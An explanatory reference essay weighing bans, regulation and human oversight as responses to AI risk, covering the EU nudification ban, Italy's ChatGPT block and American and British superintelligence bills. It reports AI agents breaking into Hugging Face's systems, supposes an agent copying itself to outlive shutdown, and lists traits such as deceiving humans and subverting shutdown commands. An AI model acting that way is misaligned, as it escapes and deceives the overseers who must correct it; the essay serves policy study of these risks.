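# Banning AI, regulating it, or keeping humans involved: which is an adequate response to AI risk?

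## The risks, the three responses and a test of adequacy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which normally takes human intelligence, such as reading a scan, writing a program or deciding who gets a loan. People disagree about how to limit the harm it can do. Some want to prohibit AI, or certain forms of it. Others would permit it on conditions that a regulator enforces. Others again would keep a person involved in what the system decides, on the theory that the person will catch what goes wrong. This is live politics. A digest of American commentary, The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), describes Senator Bernie Sanders demanding a ban on "artificial superintelligence", the governors of Florida and Utah pressing ahead with state regulation, and President Trump dismissing the warnings of AI insiders as a hoax. (Superintelligence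 means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though some bills define it more broadly.)

Many of the proposals rely on a few technical concepts. A modern AI model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by feeding it examples and adjusting the weights whenever it gets something wrong. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For example, 10,000 hypothetical chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran at full speed for 100 days. Legislators use training compute as a rough measure of capability, partly because it is easier to count. This measure is becoming less accurate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, that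 recent gains have come increasingly from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it compute for longer while it answers.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same review's estimate, so few organisations can do it. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions, with agents, which can perform tasks independently on a user's behalf. The difference matters for safety because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may have already sent an email or deleted a file by the time anyone notices the mistake.

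### Four kinds of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their "malfunctions" include both a chatbot that invents an answer and a system that escapes everyone's control. These need such different remedies that they are better treated separately. That gives four kinds of risk: mistakes and unfair decisions, deliberate misuse, loss of control, and the gradual decline of human skill and authority.

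Mistakes are the most familiar risk. The review documents a system that told people about a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when no such fare existed. In one study the review cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions, and failures of this sort could lead to a misdiagnosis or a wrongful denial of care. Mistakes also include unfair decisions. For example, a lender's system might turn down applicants from one neighbourhood more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. The 2026 review leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered, because the new edition covers only risks at the frontier of capability, so the omission is no evidence that bias has gone away.

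In deliberate misuse, the risk comes from the user, and the system may work exactly as that user wants. One example is "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) cites a study which found that 19 of 20 popular nudify apps specialise in simulating the undressing of women. Misuse also includes fraud, hacking and, at the most serious end, making weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because the developers could not rule out through their own testing that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon.

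Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and nobody can stop or correct them in time. For example, an agent might copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. The mechanism differs from that of even a very large mistake, and Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a brief by a United Nations scientific panel on this point. An ordinary system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, and making it more competent often helps. When a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions (researchers call this misalignment), more competence can make matters worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

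Sources appear to conflict on how close loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it. In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the conditions researchers had warned of (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had all been present when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The conclusions differ partly because the panel had newer evidence and partly because it uses a broader definition. Bengio and colleagues consider control lost only if regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and people did halt the Hugging Face activity. The panel considers it lost when humans cannot reliably direct,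 constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident looks like a warning under the stricter definition but comes much closer to an actual loss of control under the panel's. The panel adds that stopping this activity is no assurance that people could stop more capable agents.

Erosion is harder to see because nothing breaks. People hand a task to a machine, lose practice, and eventually cannot do the task or judge whether the machine did it well. In the clearest example from the 2026 review, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced. This is a single clinical study, and the reviewers call research in this area nascent. People can lose authority as well as skill. In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library distinguishes "active" loss of control, where systems undermine their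 overseers, from "passive" loss of control, where people stop exercising proper oversight. They may stop because the decisions are too fast or opaque, because competitors are automating, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Passive loss of control is the end point of erosion, so the boundary between the two risks is blurry. The distinction is still useful because containing a misaligned agent does not help a doctor who has forgotten how to read a scan.

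The evidence for these risks is uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that model capabilities, actual incidents and application settings already show stronger signs of misuse and crime, threats to the integrity of information and risks to critical systems than of other frontier risks. Before 2026, most of the evidence on loss of control came from laboratory tests and theory. Judging every response only by how well it addresses harms that have already occurred would therefore almost automatically favour measures against misuse and mistakes.

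### The three responses and where they overlap

"Ban" can mean several things, and arguments go wrong when people switch between them. A use ban forbids a particular application, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent, but leaves the underlying technology legal. A development ban forbids building AI above some level of capability or computing power, whatever its intended use. The House of Lords Library reports that the British campaign group ControlAI wants one for superintelligence. A pause halts development until stated conditions are met.

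Regulation means binding rules that permit AI under conditions such as testing, reporting, audit or liability. The rules may apply to the provider, who puts a system on the market, or to the deployer, who uses it in its own work. The same briefing describes a typical package from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation: compulsory testing before release, duties on developers to report, and powers for regulators to step in when a model poses a serious risk. A company's own safety policy may contain identical tests, but it is not binding, because the company can rewrite it.

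Human involvement, the loosest of the three terms, covers any arrangement that gives people a real part in what an AI system decides or does. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect, like an official who signs every refusal of a benefit. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. A human in command decides whether, where and for what purpose to use the system. Because a person can be present without being useful, some people argue for a higher standard, meaningful human control, under which the person understands what the system does, can influence it and can answer for it.

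The three responses overlap. A legal duty of human oversight, such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, is regulation that requires human involvement. A ban on solely automated decisions can also lead to human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts such decisions where they seriously affect someone, and organisations usually comply by putting a person into the process. A ban on development can also use human involvement to define what is banned. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and finds a more favourable balance of risk and benefit in semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

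The question of whether to ban AI, regulate it or keep humans involved is therefore partly badly formed. It would be better to ask how much of a particular risk a specific measure would remove.

### A test of adequacy

A rough formula helps here. It is this reference's own device and does not come from the literature:

share of harm removed ≈ reach × compliance × effect

Reach is the share of the harmful activity that the measure covers. Compliance is the share of the covered activity that follows the rule. Effect is the share of the harm that the rule removes where people follow it. All three run from 0 to 1.

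An imaginary law requires a member of staff to review every refusal that an AI system issues to someone claiming a benefit. It covers 90 per cent of the offices that use such systems, 70 per cent of those offices obey it, and their reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrongful refusals. The law therefore prevents only about 38 per cent of wrongful refusals (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378), even though each of the three rates is at least 60 per cent.

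Because the factors multiply, the result can never exceed the smallest of them. A perfectly drafted and obeyed duty of review removes at most 60 per cent of the harm if reviewers catch only 60 per cent of the errors. Working on the weakest factor first also helps most. In the example, adding 0.1 to effect brings the result to 44 per cent, while adding 0.1 to reach brings it only to 42.

The shares in the formula must be shares of harm, though it is easy to count firms or systems instead. If the 70 per cent of offices that obey are the careful ones, and they were responsible for only 30 per cent of the wrongful refusals, the calculation becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 and the law removes 16 per cent of the harm. Misuse is usually close to this case, because criminals are the least likely to comply. Displacement similarly reduces a law's effect, because the harm continues when a ban closes one app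 and its users move to another.

Combining measures can also remove more of the risk. Two measures that each remove 38 per cent, and that fail independently, together remove about 62 per cent (1 − 0.62 × 0.62). But measures may not fail independently. According to the UN panel's brief, which Common Dreams quotes, the Hugging Face incident exposed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all at once. The brief treats this as a reason to combine several layers of safeguards, which seems right, but it is also a reason not to trust a combined figure that assumes the layers fail independently.

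Adequacy also depends on timing and lost benefits, which the product does not include. If a harm runs steadily for five years and the law in the example takes effect after two, it removes 38 per cent of three-fifths of the total, or about 23 per cent. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from February 2026, the chair of the international review said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. But the review also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Even a measure that removes most of a harm may not be worth adopting if it also removes large benefits. Banning diagnostic AI, for example, would end its misdiagnoses, but it would also prevent it from finding tumours that a tired doctor would miss.

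How much of a risk a response must remove to be adequate depends on the risk. If AI systems wrongly refuse 100,000 claims a year, a measure that prevents 37,800 of those refusals is clearly worth having. The remaining victims can appeal, and officials can study the failures and improve the rule the next year. None of this is possible after an irreversible catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by severity and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. Persistence, rather than severity, is what prevents officials from trying again with a better rule.

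How much risk a measure must remove depends on how likely a catastrophe was to begin with. Suppose the chance of an irreversible catastrophe over some period is 10 per cent, and a society will tolerate 1 per cent. A measure that removes 38 per cent of the risk leaves a chance of 6.2 per cent. An adequate measure must remove 90 per cent, so if its reach, compliance and effect are all equal, each must be about 0.97. Few laws on any subject work that well. But if the chance was below 1 per cent to begin with, no further measure is needed to meet the same standard. There is no agreed figure for this starting chance. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities. The UN panel's page presenting its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no estimate of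 probability or timing. Much of the dispute over development bans is probably an unstated disagreement about the starting chance.

Risks of the same kind can also differ in severity. Fake nudes and engineered pathogens are both misuse, but a measure that cut each by 38 per cent would be a real help against the first and far from enough against the second. The test works least well for the erosion of human autonomy. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI and few long-term studies, so there is no baseline for measuring a 38 per cent reduction.

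## Bans on particular uses of AI

Lawmakers writing a use ban must describe the forbidden act precisely enough that a company can tell whether it is committing it, and choose whether to bind providers, deployers or both. An authority must then find breaches, for example by following up complaints or the work of journalists, and impose a fine or order the system off the market. In the formula introduced above, the ban's wording and the choice of whom to bind set its reach, while detection and penalties mostly determine compliance. Effect depends largely on displacement, which lawmakers control much less.

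### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a list of use bans. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) dates the start of the original prohibitions to 2 February 2025. In abbreviated form, they forbid:

- manipulating people through hidden or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
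- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them unjustifiably badly as a result
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
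- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation
- live face recognition (and similar remote identification) by police in public places, with exceptions

The bans have exceptions. Police may, for instance, use live recognition to look for a kidnapping victim if they follow the required procedure. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Act also does not apply to military uses, national security or scientific research.

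### The ban on nudification tools

In July 2026 the EU added two prohibitions to its list of banned AI uses, following a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok gained picture editing in late December 2025, and users made and shared large numbers of sexualised fakes of women and girls. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how authorities almost immediately opened investigations under two existing laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. But the Digital Services Act helps only once someone has shared an image on a platform. A directive due to take effect in 2027 will make it a crime across the EU to produce such an image and then make it public, but it mainly targets the person who does so, not the seller of the tool. Michael McNamara,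 who helped steer the new ban through the European Parliament, spoke of a perceived "lacuna in the law" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) fills the gap by prohibiting the tool. Nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. A parallel prohibition covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Police can still handle such material in investigations, and testers can check whether a system complies. Both prohibitions started to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

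A provider can breach the ban in two ways. A website that exists to undress people in photographs is illegal because of its purpose. A general image editor is illegal if it can foreseeably and reproducibly produce this material without significant technical modification, and its provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. For example, an editor with no filter that returns a nude every time someone types a plain request is illegal, however its maker describes it. The same editor with a good filter can stay on the market even if one determined user gets around it, provided the maker deals with the reported weakness. The regulation's recitals (the explanatory preamble that guides interpretation) list possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abusive users and acting on reports. Safeguards must match the state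 of the art, so a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be adequate in 2028.

Whether a deployer breaches the ban depends on purpose. A designer who retouches landscapes in an unsafe editor does not breach it, nor does someone whose system produces a nude by accident. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, describes users as barred from intentionally creating such content, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional activity. A schoolboy who uses a site at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude is therefore probably outside the ban, although the site is in breach. If he never makes the picture public, the 2027 directive would not cover him either, and only national law would apply.

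Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular generation or alteration. A woman who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to anyone altering it to show her naked. A service designed to make intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. The ban does not cover cartoons, people who cannot be identified, or pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. It also does not cover edits that don't make an existing intimate image more explicit, such as a change of background.

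The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could face a fine of 700 million, but a nudify business with a turnover of 2 million faces at most 140,000, less than four weeks' turnover. That may not deter an operator with low costs, so for specialist sites the power to order a system off the market probably matters more than the fine.

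### The first evidence

National authorities and the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), share enforcement of the ban. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that people can complain to these bodies or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudify apps were available or spreading through their services and what they were doing about it. tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* notes that such a request for information does not mean the Commission has found a breach, though the answers can lead to an investigation and a fine.

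The only published measurement of compliance from that day is discouraging. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites in the EU were still accessible, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report. This count measures voluntary compliance rather than the ban's failure rate, because no authority could have completed a case by then and some countries had not even appointed one. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, so the operators had over four months' notice, and at most one of the ten sites seems to have left because of it. Repeating the count after a year of enforcement would be much more informative.

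The Commission's decision to question app stores and search engines makes some sense, because those services partly control how users reach the tools. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study done before the ban applied, counted more than 40 million unique visitors a month to the websites it mapped. Of the traffic to the ten largest, 25 per cent came from search, 3.6 per cent from social media and 2.7 per cent from display advertising. If all three routes closed and nobody found another, about 69 per cent of visits would continue, mostly from people who go straight to the address. The long-run effect would be larger, because people who visit directly today had to learn the address somewhere, and a site that stops gaining new customers will shrink. Still, the figures suggest that the first year's results could be modest even if the large platforms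 cooperate fully.

Apps give the stores more control, since the stores review them before release. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps specifically aimed at making nudes in the Apple or Google stores and concluded that the stores had apparently succeeded in banning them. Other researchers found plenty. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* identified apps with 483 million downloads between them and more than 122 million dollars in lifetime revenue, and the stores themselves ran advertisements for some in their search results. (A download does not establish that the user made a nude image, so 483 million is no count of victims.)

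Some apps disguise what they do, which may explain part of the disagreement. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes research by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as tools such as pet-photo editors and language tutors. An app could check the user's location, language and device, then load a hidden interface for making sexual deepfakes. One trigger appeared to be installing the app after tapping an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram. A reviewer who opened the same app from the store would see only its harmless features, such as pictures of pets in human clothes.

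The figure of 400 includes both apps and websites. The researchers found 27 of the apps live on Google Play in September, with over 350,000 downloads. The network was operating before the ban applied, so it is evidence of how apps evade the stores' own rules. But an inspector who tests apps in the ordinary way would have the same problem as the reviewer, and banned apps would go undetected. AI Forensics found the network's list of related domains by taking the apps' code apart. Authorities will probably need people who can do the same quickly, since the network at one point registered about 30 new app websites a week.

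### Two earlier bans

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited, among other reasons, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and adding an age check. The order was temporary and applied only to ChatGPT, but it covered every use of the service, so it was broader than the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

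Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the sudden announcement of the block as a natural experiment. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared changes in Italy with those in other European countries to exclude anything that affected programmers everywhere that week. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days, then recovered. They also used a weighted mix of other countries to estimate how many Italians would have searched for or used circumvention tools without the block. Actual use was significantly higher, including use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from.

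The 50 per cent figure is less reliable than it seems. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by the same economists, used data on over 36,000 users and found a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The increase in circumvention is therefore the more useful finding. People who wanted ChatGPT found ways around the block within days. OpenAI still changed its behaviour within a month because it wanted to operate openly in Italy, but the operators of an anonymous nudify site would have much less reason to comply with such an order.

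In 2019 San Francisco prohibited its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, and other American cities followed. These bans are limited because a city can bind only its own staff. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban, and that officers in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. The San Francisco department said none of its five searches produced a match.

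These are minimum counts from the records that reporters obtained, and nobody knows how many searches the officers would have run without a ban. Still, eighteen known searches in several years is few for two large police departments, so the bans may well have stopped most of the use. The records show that officers could get around the bans by asking other forces to run searches, but they give little indication of how often this happened. A rule against such requests would make this harder with little extra work, as long as someone checks for them.

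### Arguments for and against

Supporters value use bans partly because they don't require weighing harms against benefits. Under ordinary regulation, a company assesses a risk, reduces it and argues that the remainder is acceptable. With child abuse material or social scoring, many people think there is no benefit to weigh against the harm, and a ban puts that judgment into law. Supporters also want to act before harm occurs. When the nudification ban began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that removing content after the harm is done is not enough. A ban on the tool can, at least in principle, take effect before an image exists. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects, makes a related argument in Entrevue (2026), saying he wanted to tackle the technology behind the images instead of reprimanding platforms.

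Clarity is a weaker argument for the ban than it first appears, because the ban is easy to apply to a site called "undress her" but harder to apply to a general image editor. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares, "This is not a strict prohibition", because it depends on the system's purpose and use. The regulation's wording also leaves room for dispute. Its operative text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while a recital accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of attempts would let 10,000 images through on a service with a million attempts, so it meets the recital's standard more easily than the article's. For general tools, the ban works much like a regulatory safety standard with an unusually large fine.

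Critics also dispute how the law defines the harm. Soares quotes advocates who fear that requiring an identifiable victim sets the threshold for protection too high. Another objection is that an AI image of a Muslim woman without her hijab shows no intimate parts as the law defines them, though she may experience it as a grave violation. The Commission can settle some borderline questions in its guidelines, which are open for comment in draft until 8 January 2027, but guidelines cannot extend a definition that lawmakers wrote narrowly. Uncertainty about borderline cases does not give the core nudify sites a defence.

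The objection about offshore sellers is more serious. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rule that the Act binds providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever they are established. Collecting a fine from a company that exists mainly as a registration in Hong Kong would be harder. Still, foreign operators sometimes leave under official pressure. Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025) reports that three sites with 100,000 monthly visits from Australians withdrew from the country after an official warning. That is encouraging, though it does not show how many of those visitors went to another site or disguised their location, as the Italians did.

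Use bans look most promising as a way to press large firms, because offshore sellers depend on those firms for customers and payment. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban at least to force large companies to think harder about protective measures. Voluntary policies have left a lot undone. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that 5,909 of the advertisements in its sample promoted domains or publishers that it had already reported to Meta. After AI Forensics exposed the hidden network, Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages linked to it, so the company could act on a large scale. However, Meta is not the provider of these apps, and the AI Act's 7 per cent fine does not apply to it merely for carrying the advertisements. Pressure on Meta has to come through the Digital Services Act, and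 the ban helps by making the advertised product plainly illegal.

Exceptions weaken a ban in a different way. If police may use live face recognition to find a kidnapping victim, they need to have the software ready. The ban then relies on officers to use it only in the permitted cases. Defenders of exceptions argue that they preserve real benefits and that a legislature might reject a ban without them. Both may be true, but a ban with exceptions needs logs, authorisations and outside checks to work.

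Finally, nudification does not require a dedicated app. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reports that AI Forensics tested the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Seven of the top nine undressed a woman when given a plain six-word request, and only 3 per cent of the tools audited had any moderation. The article presents this as a reason to think the ban will miss its target. That goes somewhat too far, because the ban also covers general systems that lack adequate safeguards, and the recitals contemplate corrective measures for open-source releases. But a publisher's later correction does not reach copies people have already downloaded, and the owners of those copies may well be among the private users whom the AI Act leaves out. A use ban can still prevent much of the harm if most abusers rely on convenient websites and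 apps. It would be far less adequate against a use where a few determined people with their own copies could cause a catastrophe.

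## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Supporters of a development ban want the law to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because they think such a system might cause a catastrophe whatever its owner wanted from it. For the same reason, they think banning particular uses would not be enough, since that approach assumes a system is safe as long as nobody uses it for a forbidden purpose.

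### The argument for a development ban

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody has a method that would reliably control AI much more capable than people.
2. A failure to control such a system could be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Developers are racing one another, so they will probably build it before anyone finds a method.
4. The law should therefore forbid building it until someone has shown how to control it.

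To reach this conclusion, supporters must also assume that a ban would prevent or delay the system without unacceptable drawbacks, though they do not always say so.

The best-known proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. In Britain, the former defence secretary Des Browne and Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, make a similar case. So does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose draft treaty, *An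 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. Some people in the industry agree. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

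OpenAI's alternative to a ban, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, is to raise limits on capability gradually as safety techniques improve. If developers learn to control each generation of AI by working with it, a ban could prevent them from finding a way to control superintelligence. Supporters of a ban can reply that this approach works only if every failure is survivable and if methods that work on one generation also work on a more capable one. Nobody can test the second condition on superintelligence, because it does not exist yet. Other critics of a ban doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, including experts who think it will never have the capabilities to do so.

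Few people on either side deny that there is a race to build superintelligence. President Trump treats it as a reason to continue. He said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The same article reports that some in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. This objection is compatible with all three premises, because a ban in one country might increase the danger if a less careful rival would build the system anyway.

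Delaying superintelligence could also delay medical cures. When an American congresswoman called for a ban in November, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because medical research using AI might save him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-year ban would cause 100 million deaths by delaying cures, and that losing control of AI would kill all eight billion people. If the ban lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, fewer than the delay would take. If it lowered the chance by two points, it would save 160 million, and the ban would be worth it. People who also count future generations will accept a ban for a much smaller reduction in risk. People who expect a reckless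 rival to take the lead may think a ban would increase the risk.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. They had announced the bill three weeks earlier in a release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The release cites the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer and says that leading companies had promised to halt development if safeguards fell behind but had taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise.

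The bill's central clause would permanently ban the development, deployment, acquisition and distribution of artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that a system qualifies if it either outperforms people in most domains or tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that excelled only at hacking and virology could therefore be illegal.

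The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

The pause applies to a larger group of systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the number every year. Because integer operations count, a developer could not avoid the threshold by doing some of the training in whole-number arithmetic. The 10,000 hypothetical chips from the earlier example would reach this threshold in less than 12 days. During the pause, nobody could train, modify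 or fine-tune (further train) a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released.

Existing chatbots could stay online, but their owners would have trouble improving them. The restriction on fine-tuning, read literally, would even stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. The department would need a way to permit such repairs.

After the pause, the bill would set up a licensing system in which a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, Stan reports. The company would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release. The bill therefore combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with regulation of less capable systems. Even the licensing requirement conflicts with current federal policy, because an executive order from the Trump administration rules out compulsory licences before release.

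The department would also monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. In a release that Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors give the examples of subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Removal is difficult because training a model to refuse requests for a cyberattack usually leaves the underlying ability in place, and users have repeatedly found ways around refusals. Where removal fails, the department could order a system disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. It would also supervise the destruction of any illegally built superintelligence. This last power is the least reassuring, because the case for the ban rests on the fear that people could not shut such a system down.

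Under the bill, individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls.

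As of December 2026, neither version was law. According to The Standard, the Senate bill is in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill is in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November midterms. Their majorities improve its chances of a hearing or a vote, but Trump could veto it, and an override would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber, including many Republicans.

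### The British bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* relies mainly on criminal offences and would create no new department. ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and says in *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wants a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in Parliament. It had not become law by December 2026, and a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law unless the government makes time for it.

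The draft defines a superintelligence as a system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally works to develop such a system, or to facilitate its development, commits an offence, as does anyone who acts with reckless disregard for the risk. It is no defence that the work was meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was part of research for another purpose. Deploying or operating a superintelligence is a separate offence.

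Much of the draft deals with what it calls precursors:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs to development. The home secretary must list computing power as one. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers, how much each one uses and, as far as they know, for what purpose.
- **Skills** are abilities that indicate a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data.
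- **Accelerants** are technical goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely. The draft lists automated AI research, and pursuing it intentionally would be a crime in itself.

Research counts as automated when an AI system acting with "material autonomy" does a substantial part of it. A company could keep its research out of this category by having a person specify or approve the objectives, designs and methods before each important stage. The development ban therefore relies partly on a human in the loop. For the precursor skills, the draft explicitly disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it does not do so for automated research. A company might argue that approval by an employee who does not understand the AI system's research plans is enough. A court could well disagree, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding the same words for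 automated research.

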